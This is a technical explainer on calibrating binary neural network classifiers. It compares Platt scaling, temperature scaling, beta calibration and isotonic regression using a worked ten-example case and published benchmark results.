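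$$\text{log-loss} = \max(s, 0) - ts + \ln\left(1 + e^{-|s|}\right).$$

The exponent is never positive, so it cannot overflow either.

Lin and colleagues tested the repair by fitting sigmoids to 110 support vector machines on each of two data sets, after fixing a separate bug in Platt's loss calculation. On sonar readings, the old and new code reached the same loss. On data from space shuttle sensors, the old code averaged 589 overflow errors and a final loss of 158.62, while the new code had no overflows and an average loss of 157.83. The average losses were close, but the old code sometimes returned a poor solution.

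An engineer can fit Platt scaling with any logistic regression package, using $z$ as the only input. Many packages penalize large coefficients by default, which pulls the slope toward zero, so the default settings are worth checking. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) switched this penalty off when they fitted two-class maps with scikit-learn. An unconstrained fit can also produce a negative slope, which would reverse the network's ranking. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) prevents this by writing the slope $a$ as $e^\alpha$ and fitting $\alpha$.

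### Softened targets

With labels of exactly 0 and 1, the loss may have no minimum. If the two mistakes among the ten examples had the opposite labels, the logits would separate the classes perfectly and the slope would grow without limit. The same happens when the map is fitted to training data that the network has learned perfectly. It can also easily happen with a small calibration set and an accurate network, even though the network wasn't trained on those examples.

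Platt's remedy was to replace the labels with less extreme targets. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative calibration examples, they are

$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}.$$

These targets come from Laplace's rule. With a uniform prior on the probability of success, its expected value after $N_+$ successes and no failures is $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$. The targets approach 1 and 0 as the calibration set grows. With 5 examples in each class they are 0.857 and 0.143, and with 500 they are 0.998 and 0.002.

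Because both targets lie strictly between 0 and 1, extreme probabilities in either direction now raise the loss. Lin and colleagues prove that the minimum then always exists. In the example with the two labels reversed, the softened fit has a slope of 0.70 instead of an infinite one. (By coincidence, that is the same slope as the plain-label fit to the original data.)

The protection has a price on small sets. On the original ten examples, softening lowers the slope from 0.70 to 0.41.

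| Logit | Label | Uncorrected | Platt, plain labels | Platt, softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.163 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.227 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.199 | 0.306 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.399 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.414 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.586 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.773 |
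| 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.837 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.169 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| **Log-loss** | | 0.496 | 0.476 | 0.504 |

The softened map has a worse log-loss on these examples than no correction, though a slightly better Brier score. That alone doesn't count against it, since it is meant to do better on new cases. But some evidence suggests that Platt's formula softens too much when data are very scarce. In *Märgendite silumine klassifikaatorite logistilisel kalibreerimisel*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärtel (2019) drew scores from two overlapping normal distributions, for which the correct curve is known. With ten examples per class, the average plain-label curve was slightly too steep and the average softened curve was clearly too flat. Across sets with 10 to 200 positive examples, Platt's formula never gave the best amount of softening. The best amount depended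 on how much the classes overlapped, which the formula doesn't account for. These simulations used only one well-behaved kind of data, so they don't provide a replacement formula.

When the classes are unequal in size, softening the targets also makes the average corrected probability differ slightly from the base rate. With 5 positives and 5,000 negatives, the targets add up to 5.29 instead of 5, so the average corrected probability is about 6% too high. Many implementations leave out the softening, which usually makes little difference when each class has thousands of examples.

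### When a sigmoid is the right shape

Platt scaling can be exactly right only if the true log-odds are a straight line in the logit. The standard case is one where the logits of each class follow a normal distribution, with different means $m_+$ and $m_-$ but the same variance $v$. In the ratio of the two densities, the squared terms in $z$ cancel. Adding the log-odds of the classes themselves, with shares $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, gives

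$$a = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{v}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} - a\,\frac{m_+ + m_-}{2}.$$

With equally common classes and mean outputs of 2 and −2, a variance of 4 gives a slope of 1, so the network is already calibrated. A variance of 8 gives a slope of 0.5, so the network would be overconfident. On the ten examples, the class means are 1.5 and −1.5 and the pooled variance is 4.75, which gives a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.70 from the direct fit.

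*Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) proves that Platt scaling's sigmoid is the correct curve when the scores in each class are normal with equal variance, but also points out that other distributions lead to the same curve. Platt did not assume normal scores, although his method is often said to. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood*, he found the scores of support vector machines far from normal and judged the density of each class to be roughly exponential. If the density of positive cases grows with the score $z$ like $e^{\alpha z}$ and that of negative cases shrinks like $e^{-\beta z}$, the log of their ratio is $(\alpha+\beta)z$ plus a constant, which is linear in $z$, as it is for normal scores with equal variance. Platt fitted the probability directly instead of modeling the two densities, so the method needs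 only the log of their ratio to be roughly linear.

When the logits of the two classes are normally distributed with unequal variances, the log-odds are no longer a straight-line function of the logit, because the squared terms don't cancel. Suppose the two classes are equally common, positive cases have a mean logit of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and negative cases have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The true probability of a positive is lowest, at 0.20, for a logit of −1.67. It rises to 0.94 at −5, because most of the extreme cases on both sides come from the more widely spread positive class. Neither a sigmoid nor isotonic regression can fit a curve that falls and then rises, because both are monotonic. In practice the error would be small here, since only about 7 cases in 10,000 have logits below −5. Platt saw this reversal as a reason not to model the scores with two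 normal curves, while Berta and colleagues propose adding a $z^2$ term to the map to allow for it.

A sigmoid can fail even when the true probability never falls as the logit rises. Suppose a network's positive logits are exactly right but its negative logits are twice as far from zero as they should be. At logits of −4, 0 and 4, the true log-odds are −2, 0 and 4, and no straight line passes through all three points. A line through the outer two has a slope of 0.75 and a shift of 1, so it gives a probability of 0.73 at a logit of 0, where the true probability is 0.5. Isotonic regression could follow this curve, given enough data.

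### Logits or probabilities as input

Some software applies the sigmoid to the network's probability $p$ instead of its logit, so the map becomes $\sigma(ap+b)$. Both versions are called Platt scaling, but they behave differently, and Berta and colleagues treat them as separate methods in *CalArena*.

When Platt scaling is applied to logits, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leave every probability unchanged, so a fit with enough data will barely change the outputs of a well-calibrated network. No values of $a$ and $b$ do this when the input is the probability $p$, because $\ln(p/(1-p))$ would have to equal $ap+b$ for every $p$. The logarithm ranges from minus infinity to infinity, while $ap+b$ stays between $b$ and $a+b$. Applying Platt scaling to probabilities can therefore worsen the calibration of a network that was already calibrated.

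For the ten examples with plain labels, the best fit on probabilities is approximately $\sigma(3.99p - 2.00)$, which restricts the outputs to between 0.12 and 0.88, however large the logit. Its log-loss is 0.504, worse than the uncorrected 0.496, even though it was fitted to these same examples. The best fit on logits cannot do worse than no correction on its own calibration set, because leaving the logits unchanged is one of the possible fits.

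Platt scaling on probabilities is useful for classifiers such as random forests and boosted trees, which tend to pull their probabilities toward 0.5. The sigmoid pushes them back toward 0 and 1. An overconfident network needs the opposite correction, an inverse S-shaped curve that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. Platt scaling on logits produces that shape with any slope between 0 and 1.

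Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, studied a case in which the right correction is known. When positive cases are rare, engineers often train on all of them but only a fraction $\pi_0$ of the negatives. This inflates the odds of a positive by a factor of $1/\pi_0$, so a network that fits its reduced training data perfectly needs the correction

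$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = z + \ln \pi_0.$$

If the engineer keeps only a tenth of the negatives for training, a network output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.09. Platt scaling can correct this exactly when it is fitted to logits, with a slope of 1 and a shift of −2.3. When fitted to probabilities, it can't correct the inflated values exactly, but it usually improves them, so the remaining error can go unnoticed.

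In simulations with a perfect base model, a million calibration cases and a base rate of 2%, the typical error in the corrected probability was nine times as large with probabilities as input as with logits (0.0031 against 0.0003). When the simulated model instead pulled its probabilities toward 0.5, using probabilities as input gave the smaller error, 0.0003 against 0.0012 with logits.

Phelps and colleagues then trained a small neural network to recognize one kind of forest cover. The data had 38,500 cases, 7% of them positive, and they removed about nine tenths of the negatives from the training set. They fitted each correction to a sixth of the data, using plain labels and keeping the original base rate, and tested it on another sixth.

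| Correction | Brier score × 100 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 2.447 | 523 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2.271 | 493 |
| Smooth curve on logits | 2.272 | 493 |
| Fixed shift of $\ln \pi_0$ | 2.281 | 500 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.321 | 519 |

The log scores appear to be totals over about 6,400 test cases, which would put the average log-loss at 0.077 for Platt scaling on logits and 0.082 on probabilities. Switching the input from probabilities to logits moved Platt scaling from last place to first, ahead of isotonic regression. The more flexible smooth curve did no better than the straight line, so there is no sign that this network's errors had a more complicated shape. These results come from one network on one split of one data set, with no estimate of chance variation. A mathematical argument also supports the difference between the two inputs, but the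 narrower gaps could easily be noise.

For a network, logits are a better default input to Platt scaling than probabilities. It is best to save them directly if possible, because a probability rounded to exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit. When only probabilities are available, the software has to cap the logits it computes from them, which Berta and colleagues do at about ±90.

### One number fewer, or one more

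Temperature scaling is Platt scaling on logits with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, where $T$ is the fitted temperature. On the ten examples, the fitted shift $b$ is zero, so the two methods give the same map, with a temperature of 1.44. Temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct the effect of undersampling, where 0.5 has to become 0.09.

Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect a shift of zero in practice. With normal scores, the shift would be zero only if the means, the variance and the class shares happened to balance. That seems a good reason to include the shift by default, since one more parameter adds little estimation error unless the calibration set is very small. With ten examples, the shift has a considerable standard error of about 0.8.

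Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, goes the other way and uses three numbers:

$$q = \sigma\bigl(a_1 \ln p - a_2 \ln(1-p) + c\bigr).$$

The derivation of beta calibration assumes that the probabilities in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. As with Platt scaling, only the ratio of the two distributions has to fit. If $a_1 = a_2$, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on logits. Otherwise its slope differs between very negative and very positive logits, because $\ln p$ is close to $z$ when the logit is very negative, and $-\ln(1-p)$ is close to $z$ when it is very positive.

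This helps with the network whose negative logits were twice as large as they should have been. Setting $a_1 = 0.5$, $a_2 = 1$ and $c = 0$ gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.98 at logits of −4 and 4, both correct to two decimals. At a logit of zero it gives 0.59, which is closer to the true value of 0.5 than the 0.73 given by the straight line that was correct at both of those logits.

Fitting beta calibration takes only an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, $\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's probability. Both coefficients should be at least zero, or the calibrated probability may fall as $p$ rises. If one coefficient is negative, Kull and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and refitting the rest.

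In one comparison on small neural networks, beta calibration did significantly better than "logistic calibration" by both log-loss and the Brier score. The logistic calibration was given probabilities as input, so part of the advantage may come from the switch to logits and not from beta calibration's third parameter.

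## How is isotonic regression fitted to a network's outputs?

Platt scaling and beta calibration each choose a curve from a family described by two or three numbers. Isotonic regression has no formula for the curve. It considers every function of the logit that never falls as the logit rises, and picks the one closest to the labels. With the $n$ calibration examples sorted so that $z_1 \le z_2 \le \dots \le z_n$, the fitted probabilities solve

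$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - q_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_n.$$

The sum is $n$ times the Brier score, so the solution has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing map on the calibration set.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of the logits, as Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*. Doubling every logit, or passing them all through the sigmoid, gives the same fitted probabilities. Platt scaling can give quite different results on logits and on probabilities, but for isotonic regression the choice affects only the values between calibration examples. Logits are still the safer input because, in single precision, the sigmoid of every logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, which erases the order of the most confident cases.

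### Pool-adjacent-violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this problem exactly. It starts by giving every example its own label as its probability, which fits perfectly but usually breaks the order. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives every example in the block the average label. It repeats this until no block has a higher value than the block after it.

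The ten examples need three such merges:

| Step | Values, from the lowest logit to the highest |
|---|---|
| Start with the labels | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Merge logits −2 and −1 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Add logit −0.5 to that block | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Merge logits 0.5 and 1 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, 1 |

The first merge produces a value of 1/2, which is still higher than the 0 that follows it, so the algorithm adds the example at −0.5 to the block. A merge can also lower a block's value below the previous block's, so the algorithm has to check in both directions. Neighbors with equal values count as one block, so the result has four blocks, with probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

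The order of the merges makes no difference to the result. A 1955 paper by Miriam Ayer and colleagues, which introduced the algorithm, also gives the solution as a formula. If $r_{i,j}$ is the share of positives among examples $i$ to $j$, then

$$q_t = \max_{i \le t}\; \min_{j \ge t}\; r_{i,j}.$$

Among the runs that start at −2 and include the example at −1, the lowest share of positives is 1/3, for the run that ends at −0.5. For runs that include the example but start at −4, −3 or −1, the lowest shares are 1/5, 1/4 and 0. The largest of these minimums is 1/3, which matches the result from merging.

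Merging is much faster than applying the formula directly. Each merge removes one block, so there are at most $n-1$ merges, and the algorithm only has to store the number of examples and the number of positives in each block. Once the examples are sorted, its running time is proportional to $n$, so for a large calibration set the sorting can take longer than the fit.

| | Brier score | Log-loss |
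|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.169 | 0.496 |
| Platt scaling, plain labels | 0.161 | 0.476 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.117 | 0.330 |

These are scores on the data used for fitting, which favors isotonic regression far more than Platt scaling. If we leave out each example in turn, refit the map to the other nine, and score its prediction for the left-out example, the average Brier score is 0.315, compared with 0.117 on the fitting data and 0.169 for the uncorrected network. The network's two mistakes account for most of the increase. Without the positive example at −2, for instance, every example up to −0.5 is negative, so the refitted map gives the left-out example a probability of 0. Ten examples are far too few for isotonic regression, but scoring on the fitting data also makes it look better than it is in larger sets.

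### Calibrated on its own data

Each block's value is the fraction of its examples that are positive. If a block has $k$ examples, $m$ of them positive, and all get probability $q$, their total squared error is $m(1-q)^2 + (k-m)q^2$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(kq - m)$, so the error is smallest at $q = m/k$.

The fitted map is therefore exactly calibrated on the calibration set. Of the three examples with a fitted probability of 1/3, one is positive, and of the two with a probability of 1/2, one is positive. Isotonic regression makes the errors add up to zero within every block, whereas Platt scaling with plain labels only makes them add up to zero over the whole set and removes their linear trend. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) states this property as a guarantee that no further transformation of the fitted values, monotonic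 or not, can reduce their squared error on the same data.

The guarantee holds for any labels, even random ones. A reliability diagram of the calibration set, with one bin per block, would therefore lie on the diagonal even if the network's logits were useless. On new data the block values are only estimates, and the value of 1/3 above is based on three examples. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that, under mild conditions, the mean squared gap between the fitted map and the best non-decreasing map shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as many examples reduce it to about a quarter. With Platt scaling, the same increase reduces the mean squared gap to the best sigmoid to about an eighth, but it doesn't remove the error that remains if a sigmoid is the wrong shape.

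### The same fit is best for every proper score

The algorithm minimizes squared error, but for two-class problems the same fitted values also minimize log-loss and every other proper score among all non-decreasing maps. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove this in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. The result was already known for log-loss from the 1955 paper, and for the Brier score and other convex functions from later work. Brümmer and du Preez extended it to scores that are not convex, such as the loss at a single decision threshold, which jumps when the probability crosses the threshold.

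One proof first shows that a group's average score never improves as its shared probability moves away from the observed frequency, then builds the solution block by block. A shorter proof starts from the threshold form of the scores, which assigns a penalty of $t$ to a false alarm and $1-t$ to a missed positive.

At a fixed threshold $t$, a non-decreasing map gives a yes decision for every example above some cut in the sorted list and a no for every example below it, so the total loss at $t$ depends only on where the cut falls. For a group of examples with a share $s$ of positives, yes gives a lower total loss than no whenever $s$ is above $t$, just as it gives a lower expected loss for a single case with probability $s$.

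The isotonic fit places the cut just below the first block whose value is at least $t$. Raising the cut would change the decision from yes to no for some examples just above it. These can include whole blocks, each with a share of positives of at least $t$, and the lower part of one more block. The lower part of a block has at least as high a share of positives as the whole block, because the algorithm merges two neighbors only when the left one's value is at least as high as the right one's. (In the block with labels 1, 0, 0, the lower parts have shares of 1 and 1/2, both above the whole block's 1/3.) The affected examples therefore have a combined share of at least $t$, so saying no to them cannot reduce the loss. By the same reasoning in reverse, lowering the cut cannot reduce the loss either.

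The isotonic cut is at least as good as any other cut at every threshold. Every proper score is a sum of threshold losses with nonnegative weights, so the isotonic fit is optimal for every proper score. If the score is strictly proper, it is the only optimal fit.

These are the best cuts for the ten examples:

| Threshold $t$ | Lowest logit with a yes | Missed positives | False alarms | Total loss |
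|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | −2 | 0 | 3 | $3t$ |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | $2(1-t)$ |

Adding up the last column over all thresholds with a weight of 2 gives 1.167, ten times the Brier score. A weight of $1/(t(1-t))$ gives 3.296, ten times the log-loss. At a threshold of 0.2, the corrected probabilities produce three false alarms, for a total loss of 0.6. The uncorrected probabilities produce the same three false alarms and also miss the positive example at −2, for a total of 1.4.

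Platt scaling with a positive slope is a non-decreasing map, and so is leaving the outputs unchanged. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing map to the calibration set, so neither can score better there, whichever proper score the engineer uses. Platt scaling can do better only on new data, so comparing the two methods on the calibration set doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

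The result makes isotonic regression useful as a reference for judging other calibration methods. In their own work on speaker recognition, Brümmer and du Preez calibrate with smooth, strictly increasing formulas, then fit isotonic regression to the evaluation labels to see how much they could still improve. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) makes the same comparison on the SRE'12 speaker recognition evaluation. It warns that the reference is optimal only because it was fitted to the evaluation labels, and would not be if it were fitted to the development data that the other methods used. An engineer can likewise compare a Platt-scaled network's score on a test set with the score of isotonic regression fitted to that set's labels. The difference is the most that any non-decreasing map could still gain on that set, but it overstates the real room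 for improvement because the isotonic fit also fits the noise.

The blocks also stay the same when the base rate changes. Suppose the calibration set contains all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives, so each negative should count ten times. The block with one positive and two negatives then gets a probability of 1/21, or 0.048, instead of 1/3, and the block at 1/2 gets 1/11, or 0.091. The extra weight divides the odds of every run of examples by ten. This preserves which of any two runs has the higher share of positives, so the algorithm makes the same merges. Brümmer and du Preez prove this in terms of likelihood ratios. If the base rate changes but the distribution of logits within each class stays the same, an engineer can shift the log-odds of the block values without refitting the map.

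### Between and beyond the calibration logits

The fit assigns a probability only to the logits in the calibration set. Any non-decreasing curve through those points has the same score on that set, so the software needs a rule for the logits in between. Scikit-learn joins the points with straight lines, and its guide *Isotonic regression* describes the result as piecewise linear. The code in *sklearn/isotonic.py* keeps only the two ends of each block, so the map is flat within a block and slopes between blocks.

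When the map is fitted to the logits of the ten examples, a new case with a logit of 0 gets a probability of 0.417, because it is halfway between the block that ends at −0.5 and the one that starts at 0.5. A logit of 1.5 gets 0.75. It would get 0.789 if the engineer had fitted the map to the network's probabilities, because the sigmoid of 1.5 is not halfway between the sigmoids of 1 and 2. In a large calibration set, the gaps between neighboring logits are usually small, so the choice between logits and probabilities rarely matters much.

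Isotonic regression can't interpolate for a logit outside the range of the calibration logits. The reference page for scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* lists three options for such a logit: return a missing value, raise an error, or use the value at the nearest end of the range. The class returns a missing value by default, but the library's ready-made calibration tool, in *sklearn/calibration.py*, uses the nearest end. With that option, a logit of 40 would get the same probability as a logit of 4 in the running example. If new cases come from the same distribution as the $n$ calibration examples, an average of $2/(n+1)$ of them fall outside the range, which is 18% with ten examples and 0.2% with 1,000. With the nearest-end option, these cases often get a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

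### Ties and lost ranking

Before running the algorithm, scikit-learn combines all examples with the same logit into a single point, whose value is their average label and whose weight is the number of examples. Without this step, the fitted probabilities would depend on the order of tied examples. Suppose a positive and a negative example have the same logit. If the positive one comes first in the list, the algorithm merges them and assigns both a probability of 1/2. If the negative one comes first, their labels are already in order, so the algorithm would assign two different probabilities to the same logit.

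Isotonic regression also creates new ties. The network ranked the examples at −2, −1 and −0.5 in that order, but after the correction they all have a probability of 1/3. This appears to improve the ranking on the calibration set. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.84 to 0.90 on the ten examples because the pairs that the algorithm merged were mostly in the wrong order.

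Isotonic regression can worsen the ranking on new data. Suppose the network's original probabilities for the three logits (0.12, 0.27 and 0.38) were exactly right, and the positive example at −2 was an unlikely event. Giving all three logits the same probability then raises the Brier refinement error for such cases by 0.011, even with the best shared value, 0.255. Using 1/3 instead adds a calibration error of 0.006. More calibration data elsewhere on the logit scale would not reduce either error.

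Menon and colleagues suggest that linear interpolation breaks most ties among new cases. That seems too optimistic for scikit-learn's version, where the fitted function slopes only in the gaps between blocks. In the running example, three of the eleven places where a new logit could fall are gaps of this kind. With 1,000 calibration examples and 30 blocks, only about 3% of new cases would fall in a gap, and the rest would share a probability with many others.

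If the ranking matters, for instance because a hospital can review only the 50 most suspicious scans, the simplest remedy is to sort by the logits. The corrected probabilities can still be used for decisions that depend on a threshold. Brümmer and du Preez also mention adding a tiny, strictly increasing term to the map. This restores the original order with almost no change to the probabilities, but it doesn't bring back the real differences in risk that merging removed.

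### What the method assumes

Isotonic regression assumes that a higher logit never means a lower true probability. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve relating the two, so it can lower some predictions and raise others. Berta and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, but a non-decreasing map can fix both because the true frequency still rises with the prediction. Menon and colleagues show that if the network ranks all cases exactly by their true probabilities, a calibrated, order-preserving correction recovers those probabilities. With enough data, isotonic regression then does so too.

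The assumption seems reasonable for most trained classifiers, and some evidence suggests that imposing it helps. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues used boosted decision trees as calibration maps on 832 combinations of a model and a two-class data set, and forcing the trees to produce a non-decreasing map improved the results. But only two of the eight kinds of model were neural networks, and the constraint may have helped mainly by limiting overfitting, which it could do even where the assumption is slightly wrong.

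When the true probability falls as the logit rises, isotonic regression cannot fit the decrease, however much data there is. In the earlier example, the network's positive logits were more widely spread than its negative ones, so the true probability fell until a logit of −1.67 and then rose. With unlimited data, isotonic regression would merge all logits below about −0.92, which make up 35% of cases, into one block with a probability of 0.24.

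That block would still be calibrated, because 24% of its cases are positive. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove more generally that the calibration error of the isotonic fit shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, even if the true curve goes up and down, provided the total amount of rising and falling is finite. But the fit would lose refinement. About 2% of all cases have logits below −3, and half of those are positive, yet they would get the same 0.24 as the rest of the block. Checking the calibration of the corrected probabilities would not reveal this problem.

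If the true probability always falls as the score rises, the fit would, with enough data, be close to a constant at the base rate. Van der Laan and van der Laan recommend reversing the sign of such a score before fitting, and scikit-learn has an option that picks the direction from the rank correlation between scores and labels. For a trained network, it is worth first checking whether someone has swapped the class labels.

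A reversal over part of the range is harder to detect. One check is to compare the share of positives in the lower and upper halves of a large block, but this is only informative on examples that the algorithm has not used, such as the test set. On the calibration set, the way the algorithm forms blocks means that the lower half never has a smaller share than the upper half, so an apparent reversal will often be there even when the true probability rises steadily. If the reversal also appears in the unused examples, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, a map that can decrease over part of the range, such as Platt scaling with an added $z^2$ term, may be a better choice.

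## Which method scores better on two-class networks, and how much data does it take?

In *CalArena*, the largest comparison of correction methods so far, Platt scaling on logits beat isotonic regression on average, by a small margin on the Brier score and a large one on log-loss.

Berta and colleagues built the benchmark from predictions that other researchers had saved. In each experiment, which pairs one trained model with one data set, they fitted the corrections to the model's predictions on a validation set and scored them on its predictions on a test set. All 19 two-class corrections start from the same frozen model and examples, so differences between their scores come from the corrections.

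The two-class experiments fall into three groups:

- **Image networks (13 experiments).** Four networks classify breast ultrasound images and four classify pneumonia images. The other five are ten-class CIFAR-10 networks, which Berta and colleagues turned into two-class networks by adding up the probabilities of all the animals and of all the machines.
- **Modern tabular networks (314 experiments).** These are 11 recent neural networks for tables of data, tested on 30 data sets. Eight of them are foundation models, which arrive already pretrained.
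- **Classical tabular models (832 experiments).** Only two of these eight models are neural networks. The rest are logistic regression and ensembles of decision trees, so this group mostly concerns other kinds of classifier.

The table shows how much each method reduced the average Brier score compared with the uncorrected model, multiplied by 100. A value of 3.39 means the score fell by 0.0339, and a negative value means the correction made the score worse.

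| | Brier: Platt on logits | Brier: isotonic | Log-loss: Platt on logits | Log-loss: isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | 3.39 ± 1.53 | 3.02 ± 1.37 | 102.37 ± 56.64 | −23.39 ± 89.15 |
| Modern tabular networks | 0.25 ± 0.48 | 0.15 ± 0.49 | 1.39 ± 2.36 | −2.91 ± 4.30 |
| Classical tabular models | 0.30 ± 0.39 | 0.23 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 2.37 | −16.22 ± 16.66 |

Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score in every group but made the average log-loss worse, because it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

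Before calibration, the image networks had a worse average log-loss than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have scored 0.693. Platt scaling lowered their average by 1.02, and log-loss cannot be negative, so the average must have started at 1.02 or higher. The tabular networks had much less room for improvement.

### How certain are the gaps?

The ± values are 95% intervals for each method separately, not for the difference between them. Much of the spread probably comes from differences between experiments that affect both methods, since either correction helps a badly calibrated network much more than a well-calibrated one. This shared variation cancels out when one method's result is subtracted from the other's. The overlapping intervals therefore don't show that the methods are equally good, but they also don't establish that the Brier gaps of 0.37, 0.10 and 0.07 are real.

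A rough check for log-loss is to combine the two intervals as if they were independent, which gives a gap of 126 ± 106 for the image networks, 4.3 ± 4.9 for the modern tabular networks and 17.3 ± 16.8 for the classical models. By this check, Platt scaling's lead is reasonably clear on the image networks, borderline on the classical models and uncertain on the modern tabular networks. The lead on the image networks is less secure than it looks, because the interval treats 13 experiments from only three data sets as independent.

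Berta and colleagues have published a results file for each method, so anyone can improve on this analysis by computing the gap for each experiment and putting an interval around it. The same files would allow a separate comparison for the two neural networks in the classical group.

Berta and colleagues also report win rates, which are less sensitive to a few large improvements. A method's win rate is the share of other methods it beats on the Brier score, averaged over experiments. On the image networks, Platt scaling on logits had the highest win rate, above 80%, while the uncorrected networks were below 20%. Averaged over the three groups, the top three methods were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and quadratic scaling (Platt scaling with an added $z^2$ term).

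### What the extra parameters add

The benchmark's averages also support including Platt scaling's shift, although the caution about intervals applies here too. Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 3.39 on the image networks and 0.25 on the modern tabular ones, while temperature scaling, which leaves out the shift, improved it by 2.81 and 0.14. The two were nearly tied on log-loss.

Beta calibration has three parameters to Platt scaling's two, but the third added little on neural networks. Beta calibration improved the Brier score by 3.17 on the image networks and 0.25 on the modern tabular ones. On the classical models, it did somewhat better than Platt scaling, with an improvement of 0.34 against 0.30.

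Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on expected calibration error (ECE) in all three groups of models. It reduced the ECE by 1.81 percentage points on the classical models, against 0.75 for Platt scaling, and was slightly ahead on both groups of networks. But Platt scaling had the better Brier score in all three groups.

Two choices affect how well these results generalize. For the two-class tabular problems, Berta and colleagues picked each model's settings by AUC, which measures ranking and ignores calibration. A network tuned by log-loss may start with better probabilities and gain less from recalibration. They also computed the logits from stored probabilities, some of which had been rounded to exactly 0 or 1. Using the original logits made no meaningful difference to temperature scaling on multiclass image networks, but they did not run this check for Platt scaling or isotonic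 regression.

### Why another study favored isotonic regression on the Brier score

Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, published a few months before *CalArena*, ranked the corrections differently on the Brier score. It tested 21 classifiers on 30 two-class data sets from the same tabular collection, with five train-test splits for each, giving up to 3,150 comparisons per correction.

Platt scaling lowered log-loss by 9.75% on average, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Isotonic regression had the larger average improvement in Brier score, 3.74%, and improved the score in 52.5% of cases.

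Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, so the results behind its 9.75% average improvement vary widely. If the other cases each got 2% worse, for example, the cases that improved would have gained about 22% on average. A minority of very badly calibrated models could account for most of that gain. An engineer whose network is already fairly well calibrated should expect an improvement of much less than 9.75%.

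The disagreement over the Brier score may come from the input to Platt scaling. Manokhin and Grønhaug don't state whether they used logits or probabilities. They do define a correction as a function from probabilities to probabilities, which suggests that they fitted Platt scaling to the probabilities directly. *CalArena* tested both versions, with these improvements in the Brier score, again multiplied by 100:

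| | Platt on logits | Isotonic | Platt on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | 3.39 | 3.02 | 1.08 |
| Modern tabular networks | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Classical tabular models | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Isotonic regression falls between the two versions of Platt scaling in every row. On log-loss, Platt scaling on probabilities still beat isotonic regression in all three groups. So if Manokhin and Grønhaug used probabilities, their results would match the pattern in *CalArena*, with isotonic regression ahead on the Brier score and Platt scaling ahead on log-loss. I think this is the most likely explanation, but it depends on a guess about their code.

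On the image networks, Platt scaling on probabilities improved log-loss by 109.52, slightly more than Platt scaling on logits, despite its poor Brier score. Scaling probabilities restricts the range of the outputs, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake but also keeps confidence too low on correct answers.

Other differences between the studies make them hard to compare directly. Fourteen of the 21 classifiers are not neural networks, and one of those fourteen just predicts the base rate, so no correction can do much for it. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, and their corrected models had less training data than the uncorrected ones. Having less data shouldn't favor either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, but it lowers the share of cases in which any correction appears to help.

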